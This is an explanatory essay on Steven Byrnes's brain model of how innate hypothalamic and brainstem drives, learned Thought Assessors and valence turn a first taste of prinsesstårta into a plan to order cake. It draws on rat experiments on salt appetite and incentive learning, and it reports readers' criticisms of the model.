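# Steven Byrnes's account of how innate drives become long-range plans

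## The parts of the model and the first bite of cake

*From hardcoded drives to foresighted plans* (2022) is an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes about how a brain that starts life with reflexes comes to hold explicit goals and make plans for reaching them. It follows one small goal from beginning to end. Byrnes once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake of sponge, cream and marzipan, liked it very much, and has wanted another ever since. No gene codes for wanting prinsesstårta or phoning a bakery to get it, but Byrnes traces both to genetically specified circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to things like taste, pain and an empty stomach. He picked cake because the innate source of the desire is easy to find. By contrast, he thinks nobody yet knows which innate circuit lies behind his occasional urge to do a silly dance in front of a full-length mirror.

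Byrnes is a Research Fellow at the Astera Institute. Its co-founder McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that the institute is putting more than $1 billion into brain-inspired AI over the coming decade. Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and, according to the Foresight Institute's page *Steven Byrnes*, worked as a physicist in universities and industry before he turned to AI safety. The cake essay is the seventh of fifteen posts in a series. He announced in May 2022, in *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, that he had finished it. The series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. Byrnes wants to know how anyone could safely use a hypothetical AGI that learns and decides on the same principles as the human brain. Its designers would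 have to make it want the right things, and the human brain is the one working example of how an innate starting point turns into wants.

Byrnes wrote a draft of the essay in August 2021, rewrote it for the series in March 2022, and last revised it in January 2026. The draft began with the goal of getting out of debt, then switched to the cake as a simpler example. Throughout, he presents the model as what he currently believes, and he doubts that neuroscientists have a consensus he could have reported.

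### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part is useful to the animal before it has learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), he argues that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume is not, and he calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex and striatum (counting the hippocampus and amygdala), which make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about another 10. Early in life, signals from these regions help the animal no more often than chance would. The regions have an innate wiring plan and innate learning rules but start without content, much as a new flash drive is carefully designed but holds no data.

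The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, and it works from birth. In *Two subsystems* (2022) Byrnes compares it to the dull part of tax software, where each line handles one particular case. It raises goosebumps when the body is cold, and when the body is short of food it produces hunger and cuts back on growth and fertility. The mouse brainstem contains a circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn about hawks from experience would probably be killed before it learned. Some of these circuits change with use. One in the mouse hypothalamus makes the animal more aggressive after it wins a series of fights. Byrnes treats that as a tally and reserves the word "learning" for storing something new in thousands or millions of adjustable connections.

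The smaller subsystem steers the larger one by sending it training signals. In Byrnes's account, the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, but humans end up pursuing social standing and squirrels end up burying nuts because their brainstems send different rewards. He acknowledges that this is too simple, and that his model resembles the discredited theory of a "lizard brain" with newer layers on top. But he rejects that theory's account of evolution, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of both subsystems.

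He also drops its moral psychology, which puts base urges in the brainstem and ideals in the cortex. He holds that a hunger striker's appetite and love of freedom both have innate roots, though those of the second may be hard to trace. He argues that a cortex on its own could only predict outcomes and would have no basis for preferring one to another. He compares it to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero and would never develop an aim such as justice. The comparison shows that algorithms of this type get their aims from their reward. That the brain is such an algorithm is a further claim, which the cake example is meant to make plausible.

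### One thought and its scorecard

Over the years the cortex builds a world-model, a web of concepts and predictions, by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting itself when the prediction is wrong. The actual input provides the correction, so this learning can happen without any judgment of what is good or bad. The resulting model contains many gigabytes of unlabeled entries, such as “pattern 8472836 is pattern 278561 followed by pattern 6578362”. Some of them represent grass, standing up, and slices of prinsesstårta. Every thought a person can have is some arrangement of these entries.

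A thought begins in what Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex. What a person sees and already knows limits which thoughts can arise. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but cannot really think that they are doing it. Within those limits, the thought may be a memory, a plan, a tune to whistle or the intention to stand up.

Hundreds or perhaps thousands of Thought Assessors then take the thought as input. Each is a small learned predictor of one signal in the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for salivation, the stress hormone cortisol, or goosebumps. If the thought is “I'm going to eat candy right now”, the forecast of a sweet taste goes up before the hand moves. Byrnes calls the whole set of forecasts the scorecard.

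The scorecard goes to the Steering Subsystem. There, fixed circuits combine it with evidence from the body, such as pain, hunger or a taste on the tongue, and produce hormones, reflex movements and valence, the signal that matters most for decisions. Valence marks the current thought as good or bad, all things considered. A thought with high valence persists, calls up further thoughts and can trigger movement. When valence is low, the thought drops out and the Thought Generator produces another. "I'll go to the gym" gives way to "what about the café?", and if the café thought has even lower valence, the gym thought returns. Rats appear to do something similar. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a fork in a maze and found activity that represented one path and then the other, as if the animals were trying out each route in turn.

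The scorecard solves a wiring problem. Genes can build a circuit that makes saliva, and it would be useful to connect that circuit to the thought of cake. But the cortex learns concepts in an order that depends on experience, so "cake" has no fixed location there. Byrnes also thinks that some of the fine wiring is random. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each one. In fruit flies, the corresponding cells connect differently even between genetically identical individuals.

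Genes can fix the output end. A certain cluster of cells in the amygdala might lead to the goosebumps circuit in everybody, while the thoughts that activate the cluster differ from person to person. Each Thought Assessor would then have an innate output and a learned input, and the innate circuits would need only a forecast in a standard format, not access to the concept of cake. Byrnes concedes that the anatomical evidence for this is not very solid. Some of the better evidence comes from Lischinsky and colleagues (2023), who studied two groups of amygdala cells with different embryonic origins. The two groups respond in very different circumstances and connect to different targets, as the model predicts, but they would account for only two of a supposed several hundred assessors.

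### Thirty seconds on the stairs

One entry on the scorecard, the valence guess, is a forecast of valence. The Steering Subsystem sets the actual valence, which determines whether a thought is kept or discarded, and it can do so in two ways. Byrnes explains them using the example of a sweater.

He is downstairs and cold when he thinks of a cosy sweater, and he goes upstairs to put it on. The walk takes about thirty seconds, during which he is still cold and has to climb stairs. He keeps going because of defer-to-predictor mode. With no strong evidence of its own, the Steering Subsystem copies the valence guess and sends it back as the actual valence. The guess is positive because sweaters have felt good in the past, and this alone keeps him following the plan. Once he has the sweater on, the brainstem switches to override mode and sets valence from direct evidence, the warmth and soft wool,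 whatever the guess was.

The two modes also determine when an assessor learns. The assessor produces a forecast *f*, and the Steering Subsystem sends back a signal *s*. In override mode *s* = *R*, where *R* comes from the innate circuits; in defer-to-predictor mode *s* = *f*. Learning reduces the difference between the current *s* and the *f* from a moment earlier, perhaps 0.3 seconds. While the mode is defer-to-predictor and the thought stays the same, the difference is zero and the assessor does not change. When an override makes *s* differ from the earlier *f*, the assessor changes to reduce the difference. After enough experience, its forecast approaches the value of the next override, even when that override is still some way off.

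An override can also bring a forecast down. Byrnes gives the example of the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder and stand at the top until the fear went away. He stood there in terror for about fifteen minutes before the fear suddenly left him, and afterwards he loved working up near the ceiling. In Byrnes's reading, the height kept the fear forecast at full strength until some innate circuit, after nothing had happened for so long, forced heart rate and cortisol back to normal. That opened a large gap between forecast and signal, and the assessor learned from it at once. This is one man's recollection, and other theories of fear could account for it too, but the mechanism does fit the awkward detail that his terror stayed high for so long and then ended abruptly.

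Each signal has its own mode, so the brainstem can override the forecast for salivation while deferring to the one for valence. Byrnes expects the real mechanism to be closer to a weighted average of the forecast and the innate circuits' result than to an all-or-nothing switch.

### The first bite

When Byrnes lifted his first forkful of prinsesstårta, his world-model already contained the idea "myself eating prinsesstårta", which a person can form from reading a menu. Lifting the fork made that idea active, and his Thought Assessors predicted a mild version of the body's usual response to something nice.

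When he bit into the cake, signals from his taste buds took two routes. One led to the gustatory cortex, in the Learning Subsystem, where they became part of what he knows about the cake. The other led to the gustatory nucleus of the medulla, in the brainstem. Circuits there combined the taste and feel of the cake with the current state of his body and set off a strong reaction: saliva, hormones, a change in heart rate and blood pressure, and high valence. Signals for sight and smell also split this way, and Byrnes thinks the duplication serves a purpose. Genes can attach an innate reaction only to a detector whose location in the brain they also fix, which rules out the cortex.

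So the forecast had been mild and the reaction was intense. A correction went up from the Steering Subsystem to the Thought Assessors and changed them. Some invented numbers illustrate the size of such a step. Suppose the valence guess stood at 2 on a scale of ten, the actual valence was 9, and the learning rate, the share of an error that one experience corrects, was 0.5. The new guess is then

2 + 0.5 × (9 − 2) = 5.5.

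A second bite as good as the first would raise it to 7.25 and a third to about 8.1, each closing half of the remaining gap.

Byrnes calls this step credit assignment. It leaves the taste reflex unchanged but adds a counterpart triggered by a concept. Before that day, his brainstem produced high valence only when cake was on his tongue. Afterward, actively thinking of eating prinsesstårta was enough, because the assessors turned that thought into a high valence guess. The salivation forecast and most of the other bodily forecasts matter mainly in the last seconds before a bite, while valence can matter long before it. Here the correction was also applied to the right concept, though this isn't guaranteed, and a diner might have come to like the café instead.

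In one sense, the cake did not surprise Byrnes. If asked beforehand, he would have said that it was going to be really good, and believed it. He calls this expecting something intellectually. Such an expectation is part of the world-model, where speech and reasoning can draw on it, and a friend's praise of the cake is enough to create one. Expecting something viscerally means that a Thought Assessor forecasts it. Only signals from the Steering Subsystem train the assessors, so a belief can change in a moment without changing the visceral forecast.

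People cannot salivate or widen their pupils on command the way they can wiggle a thumb. They have to trigger these reactions indirectly, by imagining something. Picturing baby kittens shivering in cold rain may bring on tears, because the assessor for crying takes the imagined scene as its input. Byrnes sees this lack of direct control as a safeguard. An animal that could set its own forecasts at will could give itself the satisfaction of a meal without eating one, a short circuit that AI researchers call wireheading.

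### Does the cortex start out empty?

All of this supposes that the cortex contains no knowledge until it learns some, which evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would deny. They hold that natural selection has equipped the mind with specialised mechanisms that come with information about their subject, such as faces, language or kin. Their best argument begins with the fact that no animal can observe its own reproductive success, so experience alone cannot show it how to divide its time between finding food and finding a mate. A learner without built-in assumptions would also have far too many possible patterns to sort through. And newborns pay special attention to faces when they have had almost no time to learn. Byrnes accepts most of this but disagrees about where the innate information lies. He himself uses the choice between food and mates as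 an example of something the world cannot teach, and in his model the Steering Subsystem supplies the answer. The assumptions that make learning feasible lie in the innate architecture and learning rules of the cortex, which can favour some patterns over others without containing any. He follows Morton and Johnson (1991) in tracing newborns' interest in faces to the brainstem.

Studies of infants don't easily settle the matter. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so abilities that look innate at that age may be learned. Two well-regarded books report that even newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns do this. The most useful recent evidence in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* comes from Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who conclude that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face,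 head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This supports Byrnes on movement but leaves perception open, since a cortex that doesn't yet control movement might still recognise faces.

Byrnes's own confidence comes mostly from having assumed for years that the cortex learns from scratch, tried to explain one psychological fact after another under that restriction, and kept finding explanations he likes. That is a good reason for him to continue, but it should count for less with other people, who cannot see how many explanations he would have found under the opposite assumption. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly also believes that the cortex learns from scratch, and *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, calls Byrnes's two-subsystem picture “a remarkable synthesis”. However, its author had already proposed in 2016 that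 evolved training signals shape the cortex, and so was easy to persuade.

On either theory, a brain has to learn the concept of prinsesstårta and attach a value to it, since nobody supposes that evolution put that concept into the cortex. The dispute matters more for snakes, faces and crying children. If the cortex came with ready-made concepts of those, genes could connect a reaction to them directly, and some of the strongest human motives would not need a scorecard.

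## From wanting cake to ordering it

After the first bite, the thought of eating prinsesstårta came with a high valence guess. Phoning a bakery is a different thought, and the call comes days before any cake, so the value of the cake has to be passed back to it. The textbook version of temporal difference (TD) learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward), could do this but would be far too slow.

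### Ten million vacations

At every step, a TD learner moves its previous prediction closer to its current one, without waiting for the final outcome. In the simplest version, value therefore travels back one step per attempt. If someone rides a bus for ten minutes to get lunch, the first lunch teaches the learner about the moment just before the first bite, and the second lunch about the moment before that. With steps of 0.3 seconds, it would take about 2,000 lunches for the value to reach the bus stop. A month contains some 8.6 million such steps, which Byrnes rounds to ten million. People can plan a vacation a month ahead, but learning to do so this way would take about ten million vacations.

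Byrnes keeps TD learning but gives it a better input. The concept "I'm getting lunch" is active in the passenger's mind on the bus and still active at the first bite. A Thought Assessor computes its forecast from whichever concepts are active, so this concept produces much the same forecast at both times. If the bite raises the forecast for "I'm getting lunch", it also raises the forecast for the bus ride, and one lunch can be enough to do this. Byrnes recalls a paper that reported dopamine signals moving earlier with each repetition, as the textbook version predicts, but he thinks this is rare in animals if it happens at all.

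Schmied doubts that any of this explains the cake order. In *Social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and posted in 2026, Schmied reports enjoying cake a lot but never having thought of ordering food a week ahead. In Schmied's view, people who do order ahead learned the habit from others. They viscerally model only the eating, and the rest is a story they have learned to tell, in which food arrives a week after they order it. Schmied also asks how a brain could learn that ordering leads to food when the reward comes a week after the prediction.

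Byrnes's model can account for the week between ordering the cake and receiving it. The link between the two is a belief in the world-model, which a friend or a bakery's website can supply in a few seconds. Only the cake itself needs a reward. But Schmied is right that the cake essay does not explain where the idea of phoning a bakery comes from, and imitation is a likely source. Schmied goes much further, claiming that all long-term human planning consists of socially learned habits like this one. The evidence is mostly introspection, plus the example of school-leavers who look at colleges because that is the normal thing to do. Many people do choose a college that way, but that doesn't explain how anyone comes up with a long plan that nobody around them has followed.

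### The next override

Byrnes also departs from the textbook on what the valence guess forecasts. Once learning has settled down, his assessor forecasts the average value of the next override, *R*:

guess now = expected *R* at the next override, given the current thought.

The textbook formula adds up everything still to come:

value now = expected *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here the *r*s are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

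The difference often does not matter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, got a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the next reward and the sum of all rewards were the same. The difference matters when an experience lasts a while. When Byrnes stubs his toe, it sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40. A sum would make the longer pain about twice as bad, yet five minutes later he could not say which was which. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule, in which people judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Byrnes takes it as a sign that the brain is closer to the first formula, though he doubts that either is exactly right. He also points out that a sum can imitate the first formula if the rewards can depend on the guess.

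Forecasting the next override sounds shortsighted. Byrnes imagines a jelly bean in front of him and a monster that will bite his arm off tomorrow if he eats it. The next override would be a sweet taste. He says he would leave the jelly bean alone because he is explicitly thinking about tomorrow, which makes eating it seem bad. People surely do avoid such bargains this way, but the bite is not strictly the next override, so the assessor must be giving weight to a later event because the thought mentions it. Foresight then depends heavily on what the Thought Generator brings up, and someone who forgot about the monster would eat the jelly bean.

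One reader questioned whether the assessor is predicting anything, given that its forecast can change the outcome. Byrnes replied with a made-up case about digestive enzymes, where an override of 0 means "stop making them" and 10 means "make as many as possible". Suppose the forecast is 2, and this produces too much enzyme so often that 90 percent of overrides are 0 and the other 10 percent are 10. The average override is then 1, so the forecast drifts down. At 1.7 there is slightly less enzyme, and the split is 83 to 17. The average is now

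0.83 × 0 + 0.17 × 10 = 1.7,

which equals the forecast, and learning stops. Byrnes concedes that "prediction" is a slightly dubious word for a number that helps to bring about what it forecasts. The same is true of the cake. A high valence guess keeps the plan going, and the plan is what gets the cake.

### The ladder

Byrnes orders the ways a person can think about cake by what he calls "real-ness". The list starts with idle musing about prinsesstårta, followed by a hypothetical plan to get some, a decision to do it, and finally the fork on its way to the mouth. He suggests that readers replace the cake with "asking my crush out on a date" and notice their heart rate going up at every step.

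The assessors can learn this order from experience. The most real thoughts tend to come just before an override. Less real thoughts tend to come before more real ones, since musing sometimes turns into brainstorming, and brainstorming into a workable plan. TD learning passes value back along that chain. The table illustrates the result with invented numbers, treating each valence guess as the worth of the cake multiplied by the chance that the thought ends in cake. It compares a cake worth 2, the guess before the first bite, with a cake worth 9, the guess after many good slices.

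| Thought | Chance it ends in cake | Guess if cake is worth 2 | Guess if cake is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle musing | 5% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Hypothetical plan | 30% | 0.60 | 2.70 |
| Decision to order | 80% | 1.60 | 7.20 |
| Fork on its way to the mouth | 99% | 1.98 | 8.91 |

While the brainstem defers to the guess, these numbers are also the actual valence. Idly musing about cake has a valence of 0.45. If a plan to get some comes to mind, valence rises to 2.7 and the plan replaces the musing. Deciding to phone the bakery raises it again, to 7.2. Returning from the decision to the musing would lower valence by 6.75, so the musing drops out as soon as it appears. The person ends up getting cake through a series of steps, each of which requires comparing only the current thought with the next one.

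A plan can also change. If the bakery is closed for the summer, the chance that "I'll phone them" will work falls sharply, and a plan to bake the cake at home, with a 30 percent chance, takes over. A strong dislike of phone calls could keep someone at the hypothetical stage. If it takes 5 points off the decision and none off the plan, the decision falls to 2.2, and the person keeps planning without ever calling.

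The percentages in the right-hand column apply to musings, plans and decisions in general, and in Byrnes's view a child learns them very early in life. A new goal therefore doesn't require a new ladder. When the cake turned out to be delicious, only its worth changed, and every thought on the ladder became more attractive at once. A single slice could then lead to a phone call without a long series of rewarded phone calls first.

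The psychologist Amitai Shenhav has proposed something similar in his affective gradient hypothesis. He argues that people constantly represent possible future states and how those states would feel, and that motivated behaviour is movement along the resulting slope toward better feelings. Shenhav's slope runs across different possible futures, but Byrnes's ladder can have a slope even when the imagined future is always the same slice of cake, because its steps differ in how close that slice is to becoming real.

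### A daydream and a cash machine

Byrnes explained this step differently in his August 2021 draft, *Value loading in the human brain*. In that draft, a thought survived if it produced a positive reward prediction error, meaning more reward than the brain had expected a moment before. Moving from musing to planning gave a positive error and moving back gave a negative one. “It's a ratchet!” he wrote. But the error registers only changes. Thirty seconds into a dull climb upstairs to get a sweater, a person's prospects are no better than before, so the error is about zero, and the draft doesn't clearly explain why they would keep climbing. In the present version, the level of valence matters too, and a steady positive level is enough to keep them going.

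The draft also explained differently what makes one thought better than another. The assessors compared each thought with the concept "myself eating prinsesstårta", and the closer the match, the higher the reward. Byrnes suggested, with a warning not to take it too literally, that the degree of match was roughly the probability the world-model assigned to eating the cake.

Eli Tyre, a reader of the later essay, pointed out that how strongly a thought activates the concept of eating cake is different from how likely the thought is to lead to cake. Vividly imagining a mouthful of prinsesstårta activates the concept very strongly. Opening Google Maps to find a cash machine, to get money for eggs and milk to bake the cake, hardly activates it but is much more likely to lead to cake. If activation set the valence, people would daydream about cake instead of taking steps to get it.

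Byrnes replied that some signals in the cortex must distinguish a workable plan from a fantasy, since people can tell the two apart. He did not say what the signals are. The valence guess would learn early in life that these signals help to predict good outcomes, and so would favour the cash machine. This seems to imply that adults would not enjoy fantasizing, but they do. Byrnes answered that fantasies sometimes lead to plans, and so gain a little value. He added that a fantasy can be rewarding in the moment, much as someone alone in bed can laugh at a joke they have just thought of.

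In January 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage and thanked Tyre for the criticism. He now refers only to "real-ness", without specifying what it consists of. He argues that the assessors' learning algorithm can find whatever indicators of it neuroscientists eventually find. The revision meets the objection, but it is compatible with almost any discovery about the cortex, whereas a reader could refute the old version's definite claim with an example. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because Byrnes would rather nobody worked out the details of the cortical world-model until AI safety research is much further along.

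He still thinks part of real-ness is probably how strongly the concept is active. In support, he quotes David Hume and William James on the faintness of mental images and cites a brain-scanning study by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). It followed an experiment by Dijkstra and Fleming. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) reported that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge an image to be real when the combined signal is strong enough. Each participant in that experiment did only one trial, because people quickly learn that real images are being shown.

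In the 2025 study, people looked for a faint visual pattern while also imagining one. According to the company Biosource Software, a procedure adjusted the pattern's visibility until people detected it about 70 percent of the time. The researchers concentrated on the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain. Dijkstra explained in Live Science's *Strikingly simple 'dial' in the brain* that this region is active both when people see something and when they imagine it. Its activity varied from trial to trial, and this variation predicted when people would confuse seeing with imagining. It also interacted with a network at the front of the brain that encoded whether people judged the pattern real. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, summarise the finding as a signal in the fusiform gyrus that higher regions monitor.

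That supports one part of Byrnes's claim. The cortex seems to contain a graded signal related to reality, and other parts of the brain can read it. But the participants were judging whether a pattern was on a screen, and by that standard every step on the cake ladder before the fork is imaginary. Neither a firm decision to phone the bakery nor an idle musing is a perception. If anything, a vivid daydream should produce the strongest signal of the three, which is the same objection Tyre raised.

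Later work by the same group makes it look less likely that the brain relies on a single indicator even to tell perception from imagination. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, consider two candidates. One is sensory richness, but people sometimes imagine things in fine detail, for instance to work out which foods might resemble one that made them ill. The other is the feeling of controlling the image, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also control real perceptions when they pay attention. They conclude that each gives only graded evidence and that the brain must weigh several kinds of evidence together. The brain may well tell plans from fantasies in the same way, with added evidence about means and obstacles, but participants in these experiments did not have to make plans.

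### Staying with one goal

Another reader wondered why a person's thoughts would keep building toward one goal. Someone thinking about cake could improve their valence by planning to get some, but they could also think about lying under a weighted blanket, then about calling a friend, then about scratching an itch. If any pleasant thought can come next, people should drift from one to another and never order the cake.

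Byrnes answered that the thought of lying under the blanket does not have much valence. People feel the pleasure mostly when they get under it, and some displeasure when they get out, but in between their minds soon wander. Few experiences are pleasant enough that people keep dwelling on them without effort. This answer explains the blanket case but not why someone halfway through a plan for cake does not switch to an equally good plan for something else.

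People may stick with their plans because a new goal usually starts at the bottom of its own ladder. With the invented numbers, a hypothetical plan for cake is at 2.7 and a passing thought of an equally attractive nap is at 0.45, so the nap loses. The further a plan has got, the harder it is to displace. A thought that starts higher up could still win, such as when a friend comes to the door with a nap already arranged, and people do abandon plans in such cases.

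Interruptions cause a different problem. Suppose someone is deciding which bakery to phone when an alarm goes off for a dentist's appointment. Ordinary TD learning would respond to the drop in valence by lowering the value of thinking about bakeries, and after enough alarms the plan would lose its appeal. Byrnes proposes that the brain briefly sets the learning rate to zero when attention jumps to something unrelated, so the plan keeps its value and can continue later. He calls this “TD learning with sporadic power outages” and believes that cholinergic interneurons, a type of cell in the striatum, produce the pause.

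### An algorithm run in the head

Byrnes says he has no “particularly rigorous” model of how desire turns into planning. His description of the underlying predictor is more precise, but he has only run through that algorithm in his head and has never simulated it.

A simulation could help with at least one dispute. A reader with some knowledge of control systems noted that a predictor whose target is its own output 0.3 seconds later need not settle on a constant. Any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds, including a sine wave, has zero error, and the reader wondered whether epileptic seizures might be an example of this fault. Byrnes agreed about the sine wave but replied that a predictor with an unchanging input has to keep giving the same output unless its connections are changing, and that they change too slowly to produce the oscillation. The reader answered that real neurons can fire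 rhythmically on a constant input. Both points are sound, and which one matters depends on details that the verbal account leaves out.

Another participant in the same discussion hoped to build a working model but was unsure of succeeding. The volunteer project aintelope seemed more likely to produce a test. According to its 2022 announcement, *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, the project responded to Byrnes's call for research on brain-like AGI and aimed to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in a simulated agent. *aintelope project update*, which covers the work up to early 2024, reports that the team built a savanna for its agents, gave them several instincts at once and mapped where the agents expected reward. The update mentions no test of the long-term predictor or the ladder, and nobody else seems to have published one.

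If Byrnes is right, an agent that has already learned to plan for several foods should start planning for a new one as soon as it has tasted it once, with no practice at getting it. This is the most distinctive prediction of his account, and it would be fairly easy to check.

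## Ordering cake while nauseated, and the rat experiments behind it

Suppose someone who loves prinsesstårta has a stomach bug and has to phone the bakery today to get a cake for next week. They know that by then the nausea will be gone and the cake will be delicious. The valence guess for phoning is still high, but the thought of phoning also weakly activates another Thought Assessor, which forecasts eating. The Steering Subsystem has direct evidence of nausea, so its innate circuits lower the valence of any thought that comes with a forecast of eating. As a result, the call feels slightly disgusting, which Byrnes imagines as “Yuck, I'm really ordering this huge cake??”

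He sees two ways for the person to place the order anyway. One is that the valence guess outweighs the penalty from nausea. In the invented numbers for the ladder of thoughts, the valence guess was 7.2 for deciding to order and 8.9 for the fork on its way to the mouth. Suppose nausea subtracts 15 points times the strength of the eating forecast, which is 0.1 during the phone call and 1 at the fork. Phoning then has a valence of 7.2 − 1.5 = 5.7, so the person can order the cake, but eating it has a valence of 8.9 − 15 = −6.1, so they could not eat it.

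The other way is to think a different thought. The person might imagine being someone with good foresight who makes sensible decisions, which activates other assessors and may get a high valence of its own. In the August 2021 draft, the extra motive was to avoid regret at missing the deadline for a party.

The draft also gave the bodily forecasts a much larger role. Forecasts of salivation, digestive enzymes, various hormones and goosebumps all helped make a distant cake attractive. In July 2024, Byrnes revised the account so that the valence guess accounts for nearly all the appeal of any plan extending more than a few seconds ahead. He thinks rodents rely on it exclusively for such plans, but that the bodily forecasts still have some influence in humans and probably other primates. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) explains his reasons and reviews several decades of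 research on rats. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson, who did much of that research, read an early draft of the piece with a somewhat different thesis and, Byrnes says, criticized it "devastatingly".

### A lever that signalled salt water

Robinson and Berridge reported the salt experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), which Byrnes dates to 2014. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall while a sound played. Eight seconds later the lever withdrew, and a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar-water, and a third lever signalled nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

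One night, after at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe shortage of salt, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever came out without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change. Over 80 percent of them also made the tongue and paw-licking movements that rats make when something tastes good. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, they partly went back to avoiding the lever.

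The experiment used only twelve rats, but the change was large, appeared in essentially all of them and was specific to the correct lever. The change is not evidence of planning, though. Byrnes called the rats' behaviour a foresighted plan in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), a post he has since marked as deprecated. He later pointed out that nibbling the lever was pointless, since the lever had never done anything.

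### Thirsty rats and the food flap

Byrnes says that when his children skip a meal, they get grumpy rather than hungry, and are then shocked at the first bite by how much they wanted food. Rats can be just as slow to connect a bodily need with what would satisfy it. Dickinson and Dawson demonstrated this in experiments from 1988 and 1989, which Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) describe in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar-water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty and tested them without rewards, so the rats could not learn anything new during the test. Sugar-water is the better choice for a thirsty animal, but the rats favoured it only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. Psychologists call this kind of experience incentive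 learning.

The same thing happens when a need goes away. Lopez and colleagues trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured sweet drink, then let half of them have as much water as they wanted before the test. Eight of these had earlier tried the drink when they were not thirsty, and they pressed at 40 percent of their rate in the last training session. The other eight had tried it only when thirsty, and they pressed at 107 percent of their rate in that session.

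Balleine (1992) found the same pattern with hunger, with an exception. To get a pellet, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Pressing the lever depended on earlier experience of the food in the new state, but opening the flap did not.

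Later experiments make it unlikely that a smell of food on the flap explains the result. In 1995 Balleine and three colleagues reported that when they removed the flap, lever pressing itself responded immediately to a change in hunger. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson had 16 rats perform two actions in sequence for sugar-water. Half of the rats pressed the lever first and half pulled the chain first. Afterwards the experimenters gave the rats an injection that causes illness. Eight received it straight away and came to dislike sugar-water. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to cause the dislike. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats that had come to dislike sugar-water performed the second action less often than the others did, but the first action just as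 often.

In a follow-up experiment, another 16 rats all had the injection straight away, and half of them tasted sugar-water again before the test. Only that half cut back on the first action.

### Two ways for a value to change

Byrnes reconciles these results by proposing that a bodily need can affect a decision in two ways. First, it can change the forecast. The valence guess takes feelings such as thirst as inputs, along with the rest of the thought, so a rat that has drunk sugar-water while thirsty can learn that the combination is good. Second, the need can change how the Steering Subsystem responds to the same forecast. A forecast of a very salty taste normally leads to low valence, but when the body is short of salt, an innate circuit responds to that forecast with high valence, without any new learning.

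The salt-starved rats had no experience to change their valence guess, but the lever triggered a forecast of salt, and the innate circuit responded by making the lever attractive. Thirsty rats that had never drunk sugar-water while thirsty could not use either route. They had an innate circuit that favours drinking when thirsty, and their cortex represented sugar-water as the result of pressing the lever. But the thought of pressing did not trigger a forecast of drinking, so the circuit did not respond.

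Byrnes suggests the difference is that visceral predictions fade within seconds as the outcome gets further away, while the valence guess covers outcomes much further in the future. Salt water arrived when the lever withdrew. Sugar-water came only after the rat had pressed the lever, walked to the tray and opened the flap. In his human example, someone's crush agrees to date them once they have a real job. Two months later, the person is spell-checking a cover letter. Their heart isn't racing, but the prospect of romance still gives the task enough valence to keep them working on it.

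The delay cannot be the whole explanation. In Balleine and colleagues' experiments, rats were most likely to perform the second action within one or two seconds of the first. A forecast that depended on time alone would have to fade extremely fast to affect one action and not the other, so the extra step probably matters too. Byrnes lists distraction and indirection alongside time. Balleine and colleagues considered a similar idea, that a rat has only a vague representation of the reward when it performs the first action, but they could not see why tasting the reward again would make that representation less vague. In Byrnes's model, the representation can stay vague, because the new taste trains the valence guess, which already reaches the first action.

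After many repetitions, a habitual action can gain valence of its own, and the rat may perform it without thinking of the result. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reported that the effect of tasting the food again depended on how much training the rats had received. Similarly, someone who phones the bakery every Friday might order a cake while nauseated and hardly notice any disgust, because they never think about eating it.

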